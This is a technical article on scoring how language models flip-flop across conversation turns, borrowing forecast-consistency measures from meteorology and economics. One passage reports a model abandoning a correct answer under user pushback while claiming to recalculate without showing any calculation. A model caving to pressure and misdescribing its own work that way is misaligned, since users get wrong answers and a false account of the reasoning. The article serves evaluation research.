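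Ruth and colleagues give a worked example with fourteen forecasts of the maximum temperature in Chicago on 30 April 2007. Statistical guidance for the weather station scored 0.37, a gridded version of that guidance 0.73, and the official forecasts 0.65. The Flip-Flop Index ranks the three series in the same order, at 2.2, 0.75 and 1.0°F. However, the official forecasts had climbed from 67 to 84°F and come back down to 72°F, and T1 registered no swing because each forecast either changed little or moved towards the next. Only T2 and T4 lowered the score, so this score can largely miss a slow reversal.

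The threshold strongly affects the score. Ruth and colleagues used 40 percentage points for the chance of rain. At that threshold, the series 60, 80, 55, 85, 70 scores (4 + 0.25) / (4 + 2.25) = 0.68, because none of its changes is large enough to count as a swing. At a threshold of 10 points, the score falls to 0.08 if the event happens and 0.15 if it does not. The outcome now matters because the last revision, from 85% to 70%, is above the threshold and moves the forecast towards the event not happening.

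Small changes in the answers can matter too. If the final answer is 71% instead of 70% and the event happens, the score at the 10-point threshold doubles to 0.16. The answer of 85% is then slightly closer to the next answer than 55% was, so T1 rises by one. The Flip-Flop Index falls only from 20 to 19.7 points.

Ruth and colleagues report that changing the threshold left the relative performance of their three systems much the same, so testers can still use the score to compare systems if they fix the threshold in advance. They also found that a single threshold produced slightly higher scores in summer than in winter, and generally higher scores in the southern United States than in the north. A single threshold would likewise produce different scores for questions on which a model's answers naturally vary by different amounts.

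The name "forecast convergence score" also refers to a different measure on which low values mean consistency. In *Forecast convergence score*, Pappenberger, Bogner and colleagues (2011) studied forecasts of the probability that European rivers would exceed a given flow. They squared the difference between the probabilities in two forecasts issued at different lead times, then averaged the result over many dates and gauging stations. This is the Brier score formula with the later forecast in place of the outcome.

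An adapted version averages over the turns of one conversation instead. It gives 0.054 for the sequence 60, 80, 55, 85, 70 and 0.16 for 90, 10, 10, 10, 10, so unlike the other measures described so far, it registers capitulation. But it also counts a justified change of the same size, because it adds up changes regardless of their direction.

Pappenberger and colleagues warn that forecasts of rare events can look misleadingly stable. Their average score was 0.0161 for a river's median flow but only 0.0001 for the severe flood threshold, because forecasts of severe floods were nearly always close to zero. Testing a language model mostly on very unlikely events would make its answers look misleadingly stable for the same reason.

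Ehret (2010), in *Convergence Index*, proposed another measure, for the stability of rainfall forecasts. According to Fowler, Jensen and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the quality of updating high resolution time-lagged ensemble probability forecasts*, it uses a threshold and gives more weight to short lead times. It mainly measures whether the error shrinks, and random back-and-forth movement is secondary. A weighted index could distinguish an early swing from a late one, which the Flip-Flop Index can't. But conversations have no lead time, so a score for the five probabilities would depend on weights the tester would have to invent for each turn. Scoring every run of three consecutive answers shows when a swing happens without needing those weights.

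### Counting jumps and crossovers

Other meteorologists count jumps in the series. In *Forecast Inconsistencies*, Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson compared successive forecast maps of northern Europe. They divided the average difference between two maps by the average standard deviation of the values within them, to make smooth and detailed maps comparable. They counted a change as a jump, or "flip", if it was larger than half the root-mean-square change over the whole study period. Two consecutive jumps in opposite directions make a "flip-flop", and three alternating jumps make a "flip-flop-flip".

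A single probability has no map over which to compute a standard deviation, so an adaptation for conversations has to drop the division by it. The threshold should come from many conversations. If it were half the typical change in the series being tested, the largest change would always exceed it, and the trivial series 70, 71, 70, 71, 70 would contain four jumps.

A threshold relative to a system's own average also hides differences between systems. If every revision by one model is twice as large as the matching revision by another, its threshold is also twice as high, so the two models have identical counts. This may partly explain why Zsótér and colleagues found about as many single jumps in the control forecast as in the ensemble average, even though the ensemble average was more consistent at long lead times. They did find fewer flip-flops in the ensemble average. Marchal, Bouttier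 and Nuissier (2024), in *Is considering runs (in)consistency so useless for weather forecasting?*, note that later work has questioned the relevance of the underlying index. A single fixed threshold for all models, such as the one in ECMWF's description of a jump, is better for comparing language models.

The crossover count ignores the size of the revisions. In *Forecast Consistency Verification for Climate Models*, Fowler, Brown and colleagues plot the revisions instead of the forecasts, join successive ones with lines, and count the lines that cross zero. A line crosses zero when an upward revision follows a downward one, or the reverse. In forecasts of one tropical cyclone's wind speed, 18 of 32 lines crossed. If each line had an even chance of crossing, the probability of 18 or fewer crossings would be 0.81, so the researchers concluded that the revisions lacked structure.

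A 50% reversal rate is the right baseline when the direction of each revision is independent of the one before, but a model that samples each answer independently from the same distribution would reverse direction about two thirds of the time through noise alone. Of three different answers from such a model, the second is equally likely to be the highest, the lowest or the one in between. When it is the highest or the lowest, the second revision reverses the first.

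A short conversation contains too few revisions to test for randomness on its own. The revisions in the series 60, 80, 55, 85, 70 are two rises and two falls, and they cross zero three times, the most possible. Two of the six possible orders alternate perfectly, so even this most extreme pattern has a one-in-three chance of arising at random. Fowler and colleagues faced the same problem with hurricanes. They joined many short series, with gaps between them, and judged that comparing forecasting models was more straightforward than testing each for randomness.

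The number of crossovers also depends on the reference line. If a tester counts how often the answers cross 50%, the series 60, 80, 55, 85, 70 has no crossings and looks perfectly consistent, because every answer leans towards "yes". A biased model's answers can swing widely on the wrong side of the line without ever crossing it. Counting how often the revisions cross zero avoids this problem, because the count doesn't depend on where the answers lie on the scale.

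Revisions can be biased, with most of them going the same way. Answers of 90, 60, 55, 25 and 20% fall by 30, 5, 30 and 5 points, so the revisions never cross zero. To allow for this bias, Fowler and colleagues give the option of counting crossings of the average revision, here −17.5 points, which gives three. Those crossings show that the answers fell unevenly, but the user never saw them rise. Counting crossings of zero is therefore better for scoring flip-flops in a conversation.

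### The measures side by side

The table shows each measure for six made-up conversations. The jump threshold is 17.7 points, half the root-mean-square revision across all six. A higher Ruth–Glahn score means more consistency, while higher values of the other measures mean more movement or more reversals.

| Answers (%) | Flip-Flop Index (points) | Ruth–Glahn score (40-point threshold) | Jumps / flip-flops | Crossovers (out of 3) | Mean squared change |
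|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 80, 55, 85, 70 | 20.0 | 0.68 | 3 / 2 | 3 | 0.054 |
| 20, 80, 20, 20, 20 | 20.0 | 0.43 | 2 / 1 | 1 | 0.180 |
| 90, 10, 90, 90, 90 | 26.7 | 0.38 | 2 / 1 | 1 | 0.320 |
| 90, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 4 / 0 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 70, 71, 70, 71, 70 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0 / 0 | 3 | 0.0001 |

The first two rows have the same Flip-Flop Index, although one model reversed direction three times and the other made a single large swing. Fowler and colleagues (2017) object to combined measures for this reason and prefer to report the size and randomness of revisions separately. They describe the Flip-Flop Index as combining a size threshold with a ratio of flip-flops, but the index has no such threshold, and the description fits the Ruth–Glahn score better. Their main objection still holds, but reporting a crossover count next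 to the index largely addresses it.

Crossovers are a poor measure alone because changes of one point can produce the maximum count, as the last row shows. The Ruth–Glahn score is perfect for both capitulation and drift, so it fails to distinguish them, as does the Flip-Flop Index. The jump count separates them, with one jump for capitulation and four for drift, but those four would disappear if the threshold were slightly above 20 points.

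### Answers with no order

None of these formulas works directly when the answers are names or options. If a model says that a painting is by Manet, then Monet, then Manet, there is no distance between the two painters to add up. The following index adapts the Australian one to such answers and has no published precedent in weather forecasting:

unordered index = (number of changes − (number of distinct answers − 1)) / (n − 2)

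If the answer never changes, the index is zero. The series A, B, A, C, A has four changes and three distinct answers, so its index is (4 − 2) / 3 = 2/3.

In the original formula, the range is the shortest distance a series could travel and still include all its values. Similarly, a sequence of unordered answers must contain at least one fewer change than it has distinct answers. The numerator is therefore the number of times the model returned to an answer it had abandoned. The sequence A, B, A, B, A scores 1, the maximum. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", the score equals the Flip-Flop Index with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0.

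Like the original measure, the adaptation misses changes that never reverse. A model that names five different painters in five turns scores zero, because it never returns to an earlier answer. This is worse than with numbers, where zero could mean a sensible trend, because five unrelated names don't form a trend. Testers should therefore report the number of distinct answers as well. They also need to decide beforehand which wordings count as the same answer, or "Manet" followed by "Édouard Manet" will count as a change.

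### Which index to use

For probabilities, the Flip-Flop Index is the best main measure of swings, because it needs neither a threshold nor an outcome and its unit is easy to understand. The net change should always be reported with it. When the number of reversals matters as well as their size, a crossover count pooled over many conversations can be added. The Ruth–Glahn score is suitable when there is a good reason to use a particular threshold and the correct answer is known.

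For other numbers, the index has the unit of the answer, so averaging it over questions about temperatures and populations would be meaningless. One can instead divide each score by the standard deviation of the model's answers to the same question in fresh conversations, much as Zsótér and colleagues scaled their maps. If those answers have a standard deviation of 50,000 for a city's population, and the index is 150,000, the scaled score is 3. Noise alone would give a scaled score of about 0.73 with five normally distributed answers. For quantities that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, taking base-10 logarithms of the answers before computing the index makes sense. Answers of 1 million, 10 million and 1 million then score 1, which means a tenfold swing.

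For labels with no natural order, the tester uses the unordered index, along with the number of distinct answers and whether the last answer matches the first. The tester can number ordered labels such as "unlikely", "possible" and "likely" from 1 to 3 and use the ordinary formula, if willing to treat the steps between them as equal.

For any type of answer, an average over conversations hides how the scores are distributed. A model that scores 5 points in every conversation has the same average as one that scores 100 points in one conversation out of twenty and zero in the rest. Griffiths and colleagues instead plot how often the index exceeds 5, 10, 15 and so on, which would show the difference. They leave out any series with a missing forecast. A tester who leaves out conversations with refusals in the same way should report how many were removed, because the exclusion would drop the least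 stable conversations of a model that refuses under pressure.

Models should also answer the same questions, since some questions may cause more flip-flopping than others. In northern Australia, forecasts of wind direction flip-flopped more in summer than in winter, which Griffiths and colleagues attribute to the relative stability of the climate in the two seasons rather than to a difference in skill.

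## Scoring many sampled answers at each turn

If a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability 0.7, two independent samples will differ 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), even though the model's belief hasn't changed. A tester who sees only one answer per turn can't tell these chance differences from real revisions. To separate the two, the tester can sample many answers at each turn and compare each set with the next, much as meteorologists compare successive ensembles of forecasts.

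### The distance between two ensembles

Richardson, Cloke and Pappenberger (2020), in *Evaluation of the consistency of ECMWF ensemble forecasts*, introduced a measure for this purpose, and the cyclone-track study by Richardson and colleagues uses it too. Its basis is a divergence, a number that is zero when two ensembles have the same distribution and grows as they move apart:

divergence = mean distance between the two ensembles − ½ × mean distance within the first − ½ × mean distance within the second

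The first term pairs every member of one ensemble with every member of the other. Each of the remaining two terms pairs every member of one ensemble with every member of the same ensemble, including itself.

Suppose three sampled replies put a bill's chances at 20, 30 and 40%, and three replies at the next turn put them at 30, 40 and 50%. The mean distance between the sets is 12.2 points and the mean distance within each is 8.9. Subtracting half the mean distance within each set gives a divergence of 12.2 − 4.4 − 4.4, or about 3.3 points. If all three replies had given 30% at the first turn and 40% at the next, the divergence would have been 10 points. The average rises by 10 points in both cases, but the divergence is smaller in the first because the sets overlap. For the model that answers "yes" 70% of the time, the mean distance is 0.42 both between and within large sets of answers, so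 the divergence is 0.42 − 0.21 − 0.21 = 0.

When each ensemble has only one member, there is no spread to subtract, so the divergence is the absolute difference between the two members. The same formula can therefore score a control forecast or an ensemble mean.

Many other formulas measure the distance between two distributions. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, compare several for judging a climate model against a limited number of observations. They call a divergence proper if the true distribution gets the best expected value, as with a proper scoring rule. The divergence above is proper for any number of observations, but the area between two cumulative distribution curves is not. If the truth is uniform between 0 and 1 and there is one observation, the true distribution has an expected area of 1/3, while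 a forecast that puts all its probability on 0.5 does better, with 1/4. In their simulations, overly narrow forecasts kept this advantage with up to 25 observations, which is about as many samples as a tester might draw per turn.

### The divergence index

The divergence index adds up the divergences between successive ensembles and subtracts the divergence between the first and the last, to remove any overall trend:

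divergence index = (sum of successive divergences − divergence between first and last) / (n − 1)

The formula is from the cyclone-track study, and n is the number of ensembles. Both that study and the 2020 paper write the divisor as L − 1, but the 2020 paper includes an additional ensemble from the time of the event, so its divisor equals n − 2. The two versions rank series of equal length identically. The examples below use n − 1.

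The divergence index resembles the Flip-Flop Index, but it subtracts the distance between the first and last forecasts, rather than the range, from the total movement. For single forecasts of 20%, 80% and 20%, the total movement is 120 points, the range is 60 and the distance between the first and last forecasts is zero. Dividing both results by n − 2, which is 1 here, gives a Flip-Flop Index of 60 points and a divergence index of 120.

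Richardson and colleagues also report the mean divergence, which includes the trend. Both the European and the American ensembles had a large mean divergence for Hurricane Laura, but only the European one had an exceptional divergence index, because the American forecasts started too far east and mostly moved in one direction.

### What the index showed for European winters

The 2020 study applied the index to two large-scale weather patterns that bring warm or cold spells to Europe in winter, the North Atlantic Oscillation and Scandinavian blocking. It covered 361 winter days between December 2015 and February 2019. For each day, the researchers compared ECMWF forecasts issued one to fifteen days ahead, each with 50 members, and measured the patterns' strength in climatological standard deviations.

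For the North Atlantic Oscillation, the mean index was 0.42 for the control forecast, 0.14 for the ensemble mean and 0.01 for the full ensemble. Richardson and colleagues take this as evidence that ensembles reduce jumpiness. Ensembles probably do, but much of the gap between the ensemble mean and the full ensemble comes from the formula. If two large, normally distributed ensembles have a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.2 apart, the divergence between the means is 0.2, while the divergence between the full ensembles is only about 0.011. So we can't conclude from these figures that the full ensemble was fourteen times steadier than its mean.

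The comparison of individual cases is more convincing. Large jumps in the control forecast often occurred without a matching jump in the ensemble as a whole. Similarly, a language model's single answers could change a lot from turn to turn while the distribution they are sampled from hardly changes.

The largest jumps between ensembles tended to occur seven to nine days ahead. Close to the event, successive ensembles agree because they have little time to diverge. Towards the end of the fifteen days, the forecasts no longer reflect the starting conditions, and each ensemble becomes a sample of typical winter weather. Two such samples differ only because they have a limited number of members. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) illustrates this with simulated forecasts whose ensemble mean ends up fluctuating randomly around the long-run average. Between these extremes,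 an ensemble can be narrow enough to favour one outcome and still be wrong about it, so the next ensemble can differ greatly.

The control forecast behaves differently because it has no spread. At long lead times, two control forecasts differ as much as two random winter days, which is 1.13 standard deviations on average if the climate is normally distributed. The control's average jump was still growing towards that value at day fifteen.

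A language model that picks at random between two options at every turn would also have a divergence close to zero, as would one that always gives the same answer. A low divergence therefore doesn't show whether the model's answers are correct.

### When a flip-flop is something else

The study's most inconsistent blocking forecasts were for 14 December 2018. The 5 December ensemble favoured blocking, the 7 December ensemble mostly did not, and the 9 December ensemble favoured it again. Judged by that index alone, the 7 December forecast had dropped a correct prediction of blocking.

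The researchers followed both weather patterns through each forecast and found that the swing came from two different errors. The ensemble of 5 December reached blocking by a route that the atmosphere did not take. The ensemble of 7 December followed the real evolution more closely up to 11 December, with less spread, but then ended the blocking too soon. The researchers therefore advise against diagnosing a flip-flop from one index.

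Labels can hide just as much about a model's answers in a conversation. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* gives an example in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to work out whether a number would be above or below 93.5 after 54 rounds of arithmetic. The true value was 87. The model calculated 93 and answered "smaller", which was correct. When the user disagreed fairly confidently, the model said it was recalculating but showed no calculation, gave 94, and answered "larger". The label reversed although the number changed by only 1, and both numbers were wrong. Collecting the number or the reason behind each answer makes such cases visible.

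### Yes-or-no answers and named options

For answers without a numerical scale, the divergence takes a simple form. Count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and let p and q be the shares of "yes" at two turns. The mean distance between the sets is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and half the mean distances within them are p(1 − p) and q(1 − q). Subtracting gives:

p + q − 2pq − p + p² − q + q² = (p − q)²

With several named options, the distance between any two different answers can count as 1. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of option i, the mean distance between the sets is 1 − Σpᵢqᵢ, and the same subtraction gives:

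divergence = ½ Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues derive the sum without the ½ from the Brier score. The ½ makes the formula match the one for two options and gives it a maximum of 1. If the shares for Manet, Monet and Degas change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the divergence is ½(0.09 + 0.09 + 0) = 0.09.

Using these shares in the index is an adaptation. In the nearest weather precedent, *Skill and consistency of ECMWF forecasts of Atlantic tropical cyclone genesis*, Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2025) score forecasts of whether a tropical storm will form, using the absolute difference |p − q| instead of its square. The table shows both versions for made-up shares of "yes" over four turns.

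| Shares of "yes" | Mean divergence, (p − q)² | Divergence index, (p − q)² | Divergence index, \|p − q\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, three steps of 0.2 contribute 0.04 each, for a total of 0.12. The change from first to last is 0.6, which contributes 0.36, so the index is (0.12 − 0.36) / 3 = −0.08. In the second row, each of the three steps contributes 0.36, and the index is (1.08 − 0.36) / 3 = 0.24.

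The value is negative because squaring makes one large change count for more than several small ones that add up to it. A gradual trend always scores below zero, and a trend completed in a single step scores exactly zero. The squared index can therefore separate slow drift from sudden capitulation, which the Flip-Flop Index can't do. But zero no longer separates trends from swings. The third row contains a reversal of 10 points, and its index is still negative because the trend outweighs the reversal.

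The absolute version avoids this problem because every one-way series scores zero. But it uses |p − q|, the area measure that Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found improper, and its sampling error is harder to remove. For most tests the squared version is better, reported with the mean divergence to show capitulation and with the shares themselves for any conversation that matters.

### How much of the movement is noise

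The tester observes only samples, so two turns with identical true shares will rarely produce identical observed ones. If the true share is p at both turns and the tester draws M independent answers each time, the squared difference between the observed shares averages:

noise floor = 2p(1 − p) / M

With M = 1 and p = 0.7, this gives the 0.42 from the start of the section. At p = 0.5, the floor is 0.05 for 10 samples, which is what a real change of 22 points would produce, and 0.01 for 50 samples, which is what a real change of 10 points would produce. The floor is lower when p is further from 0.5. For example, it is 0.018 for 10 samples at p = 0.9.

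A single comparison can be off by much more than the average. Two sets of 10 answers from a model that is always split 50–50 will differ by 30 percentage points or more about 26% of the time. With sets of 50, that happens about 0.4% of the time.

Weather ensembles have the same problem. The 2025 study simulated 10,000 series for each of four ways the probability of a storm might rise over 17 forecasts. With 50 members, sampling alone never pushed the absolute index above 10 percentage points. With 20 members, the index exceeded 10 points in more than 5% of series for the jumpiest of the four. The real forecasts for the eastern Atlantic had a median of 8.75 points, higher than sampling could readily explain, so the researchers looked for other causes. Richardson recommends adapting the divergence index to account for ensemble size.

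For independently sampled answers, the adaptation is straightforward. If p and q now stand for the observed shares, the corrected divergence is:

(p − q)² − p(1 − p)/(M − 1) − q(1 − q)/(M − 1)

This is the same as leaving each answer's comparison with itself out of the averages within each set. In the index as a whole, the noise from the first and last turns cancels out, because each contributes once to the sum and once to the amount subtracted. Only the middle turns need a correction:

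corrected index = index − 2/(n − 1) × sum over the middle turns of p(1 − p)/(M − 1)

Suppose 10 samples at each of four turns give shares of 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5. The uncorrected index is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 − 0) / 3 = 0.047. The middle turns contribute 0.21/9 + 0.24/9 = 0.05, so the correction is 2/3 × 0.05 = 0.033, which leaves a corrected index of 0.013.

The correction is right on average, but any single corrected value can still be far off. Testers should keep negative values when they average over questions, because replacing them with zeros would bring the upward bias back.

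Setting the sampling temperature to zero doesn't eliminate the noise. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) lists three sources of variation in repeated AI forecasts: the random choice of words, differences in what a search tool retrieves, and small irregularities in the computation that users generally can't switch off. If a model searches the web, a tester studying only the conversation should give every sample the same search results. Otherwise, a change in the pages could look like a change in the model's answer.

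### Branching or independent conversations

A tester can collect M answers per turn by branching, which means stopping one conversation just before the model replies and sampling M replies to the same transcript. Alternatively, the tester can run M separate conversations from the beginning with the same user messages. Both methods use a similar number of replies. Branching measures how much the next answer varies after one particular history, while separate conversations measure the range of answers that different users would receive, including differences that build up from earlier replies.

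The share of "yes" answers at the second turn can differ depending on whether they are sampled from one transcript or across separate conversations. Suppose 70% of first answers are "yes". After a "yes", the model says "yes" again 95% of the time, and after a "no", it switches to "yes" 60% of the time. Branching from a transcript that contains "yes" gives a second share of 0.95, and branching from one that contains "no" gives 0.60. Across separate conversations, the share is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60, or about 0.85. Someone who samples many replies at every turn but continues from only one may therefore record swings that depend on which reply happened to be continued.

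The exact wording of a model's earlier reply seems to matter little. When *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* replaced that reply with another of the model's samples on the same side, the largest shift in 30 comparisons was 4.6 points. But the side the reply takes matters, because most models tend to return to their usual answer. So it is reasonable to branch from one transcript for each answer the model gives and to weight the results by how often it gives that answer.

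With separate conversations, the divergence can miss changes because it compares only the overall shares of each answer. If half of the conversations switch from "yes" to "no" and the other half from "no" to "yes", both shares stay at 0.5 and the divergence is zero, even though every user saw the answer change. The tester therefore also needs to score each conversation individually, with the Flip-Flop Index or a count of changes.

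They also need a different noise correction, because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to repeat it. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed their answers 0 to 1.1% of the time when the user did not object, on the hardest arithmetic questions used for each model. Independent samples would have disagreed 27 to 41% of the time, so the formula for independent samples would subtract too much noise.

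The solution is to calculate the noise from the changes in each conversation's answer. Each conversation scores +1 if it moves to "yes", −1 if it moves to "no" and 0 if it stays the same. The noise is the sample variance of these scores divided by the number of conversations. For example, if three of 20 conversations move to "no" and one moves to "yes", the share of "yes" falls by 0.1, say from 0.6 to 0.5. The squared difference and the noise are both 0.01, so the corrected divergence is zero. The formula for independent samples would give a corrected divergence of −0.016. The index needs this correction for each pair of successive turns and for the first and last turns as a pair.

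Having many turns doesn't make up for having few conversations. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) warns that consecutive turns are not independent, so pooled turns can carry much less information than their number suggests. The same applies to branches, since 500 replies to one transcript all share a single conversation history. Margins of error should come from resampling whole conversations, or whole questions when the aim is to generalise to new questions.

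Some testers give every model the same transcript to make the comparison fairer. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) has one model write the last reply in a conversation that another model began. The score reflects both how well the first model handled the early turns and how well the second continued. Testers can use a shared transcript to compare how models react to one message, but not to learn how a model would have revised its own answers.

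For some errors, it makes little difference whether answers are sampled from branches or from separate conversations. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B still answered wrongly after one repetition. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. For most of these questions, the share of wrong answers would therefore stay steady with either method. When the user supplied the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75 to 95% of cases, depending on the phrasing.

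Branching suits a test of one message, because the tester can draw replies to the same history with and without that message. Separate conversations are better for measuring flip-flops over a whole conversation, because they let the model's earlier answers influence later ones. A tester with a larger budget can combine the two methods by running 20 conversations, drawing ten replies at each turn, and continuing each conversation from only one of them. That gives 200 answers per turn and shows whether answers vary mainly within histories or between them, though the margin of error still depends mostly on the 20 conversations.

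## Testing whether revisions follow the evidence

A model that ignores everything the user tells it gets a perfect score of zero on the Flip-Flop Index. Testers shouldn't expect a good model to score zero, because a model that uses evidence well will sometimes reverse its answer when the next piece of evidence points the other way. Economists have worked out what rational revisions should look like on average, and their tests don't require knowing the correct answer or judging how strong each piece of evidence was.

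### Why good revisions are unpredictable

A rational forecaster may expect to change a forecast, but the average of the possible new forecasts, weighted by their chances, should equal the current one. A forecaster who gives a bill a 60% chance of passing today but expects to say 70% tomorrow already has a reason to say 70% today. Suppose instead that a committee has a 75% chance of approving the bill tomorrow. Approval might raise the forecast from 60% to 72%, and rejection might lower it to 24%. The weighted average is 0.75 × 72% + 0.25 × 24% = 60%, which is today's forecast.

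If someone follows Bayes' rule, their probabilities form a martingale, meaning that the expected next revision is always zero, whatever the earlier revisions were. If rises and falls are also equally likely at each step, about half of all successive pairs of revisions will reverse direction. A model whose revisions almost never reverse, over many conversations, may be reacting too slowly, so that each piece of news still affects its answers several turns later.

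The figure of one half depends on the symmetry. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, study how changes of mind relate to gains in certainty. Their 2019 draft includes an example in which two politicians take turns to speak, with a one-in-four chance on each turn of a gaffe that loses the speaker the election. The first speaker's chance of winning is 3/7. It rises to 4/7 after a turn without a gaffe, because the rival must now speak, and returns to 3/7 if the rival also avoids one. Until someone makes a gaffe, each of a perfect forecaster's revisions reverses the one before, and four successive forecasts have a Flip-Flop Index of 14 points. Each small, likely revision is balanced by the chance of a large one in the other direction.

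### Regressing each revision on the one before

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls forecasts weakly efficient if their revisions and errors are uncorrelated with past revisions. The simplest test fits a straight line to pairs of successive revisions:

revision = a + b × previous revision

The slope b should be zero. A positive slope means revisions tend to continue in the same direction, a sign of underreaction. A negative slope means they tend to undo one another, a sign of overreaction. If a model always moves the same fraction k of the way from its last answer to the one the evidence supports, the slope is 1 − k. A model that moves halfway has a slope of 0.5, and one that overshoots by a fifth has a slope of −0.2.

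Economic forecasters tend to underreact. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of 51 tests showed a positive correlation between revisions. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had earlier examined about 1,200 revisions made between 1978 and 1982 and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, in a pattern consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes. Griffiths and colleagues found a similar reluctance among weather forecasters.

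Computer weather models have no reputation to protect, and the limited evidence suggests that they don't underreact in this way. *Is Change Good?* (Fowler, 2011) examined series of 14 temperature, pressure and wind forecasts for four American cities. None of the revision series had a significant positive correlation, and the wind forecasts for Los Angeles zigzagged more than chance would explain. Fowler suggests that consistent revisions may be less of a fault in weather forecasting than in economics, because weather information may arrive gradually. But gradual news makes rational revisions smaller without making their direction predictable.

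Fowler also used the Wald–Wolfowitz test, which counts runs (unbroken stretches of revisions in the same direction). Too few runs indicate a trend in the revisions. The test ignores the size of each revision, so one extreme value can't distort it. Its result can therefore differ from the regression's. When Fowler and colleagues tracked the forecast area of a patch of snowfall, the revisions had only two runs, which would happen by chance 3.6% of the time, but the revisions' correlation of 0.299 was not significant.

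Like the crossover count, both tests reveal little about a single conversation. With fewer than eight revisions, even a series in which all the rises come before all the falls can't reach the usual 5% significance level in the runs test. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) shows that pooling forecasts of different events makes tests of efficiency more powerful when each series is short. Conversations can be pooled in the same way. A conversation with five answers provides only three pairs of successive revisions, but 200 such conversations provide 600.

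Sampling noise can look like overreaction, because an answer that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one. If the noise in each answer is independent with variance σ², and the evidence itself causes unpredictable revisions with variance v, the expected slope is:

b = −σ² / (v + 2σ²)

With no evidence, the slope is −0.5. If the standard deviation is 5 points for the noise and 10 points for the revisions caused by evidence, the slope is −0.17, even though the model uses the evidence perfectly. Averaging ten independent replies at each turn before running the regression changes the slope to −0.02.

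### Accurate at every turn and still inefficient

*Efficient probability sequences* (Regnier, 2014) extends Nordhaus's idea to probabilities issued at many lead times. It defines a forecasting system as efficient if no formula using only the forecasts so far could improve on the latest one. An efficient system is calibrated at every lead time, so a 90% forecast issued a week ahead should come true as often as one issued the day before, though such confident forecasts should be rarer a week ahead.

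Regnier compares two made-up systems that first forecast either 60% or 40% and then either 80% or 20%. Both are perfectly calibrated at each stage, and both improve from a Brier score of 0.240 to 0.160. Only the averages of the second forecasts reveal the difference:

| First forecast | Average second forecast, efficient system | Average second forecast, inefficient system |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 44% |
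| 40% | 40% | 47% |

In the inefficient system, a first forecast of 60% is followed by a predictable fall, averaging 16 points. The first forecast also contains information missing from the second. When the second forecast is 80%, the event always happens if the first was 60%, but only 72% of the time if the first was 40%. Combining the two forecasts improves the final Brier score to 0.149.

A test that scores each turn of a conversation separately would miss this fault, however many conversations it included. Comparing the forecasts with each other reveals it, even when the outcomes are unknown.

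Regnier later applied the method to real forecasts in *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times*. The article finds evidence that the US National Hurricane Center's wind-speed probabilities and statistical election forecasts could both be improved without new predictors, which means the hurricane forecasts did not fully use the available information.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin's test compares how much a forecaster's probabilities move with how much more certain the forecaster becomes. It measures movement as the sum of the squared revisions, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the probability p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

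The proof takes one line of algebra. If a probability changes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Before the new evidence arrives, p is known and the expected value of q is p. The right-hand side therefore has an expected value of zero, and so does its sum over any number of steps.

If a model answers 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9 in turn, its four revisions of 0.2 and one of 0.4 give a movement of 4 × 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.32. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a reduction of 0.16, so the answers moved twice as much as that reduction would suggest. All the excess comes from the two returns from 0.7 to 0.5, which contribute 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 each. Steps that start at 0.5 contribute nothing, because 2p − 1 is zero there.

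This series might still be entirely correct. Suppose the user gives the model a report that is right 70% of the time, then an equally reliable one that contradicts it, then another such pair, and finally a supporting report that is right 90% of the time. If the reports are independent, Bayes' rule gives exactly those six probabilities. The identity holds on average across everything that might have happened, and this user happened to receive conflicting reports.

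The Hurricane Sandy forecasts that Regnier quotes illustrate the same point. In October 2012, the National Hurricane Center put the probability of tropical-storm-force winds in New York City on the 29th at 14, 31, 42, 80 and then 92%, and the winds occurred. Counting the outcome as a final step to 100%, the movement was 0.21 and the fall in uncertainty 0.12, although the forecasts never reversed. For the 28th, the probabilities were 6, 6, 11 and 4%, and the winds did not occur. The movement was then 0.009 and the fall 0.056. Movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty when the outcome is surprising and is smaller when the outcome is expected, so only an average over many events can show whether the forecaster tends to err in one direction.

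Extreme swings are an exception. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.07. Answers of 50, 90, 10, 90 and 10% have a total movement of 2.08, just over that threshold. No amount of stability in one series can count against a forecaster in this way, because a Bayesian may become certain through many tiny steps.

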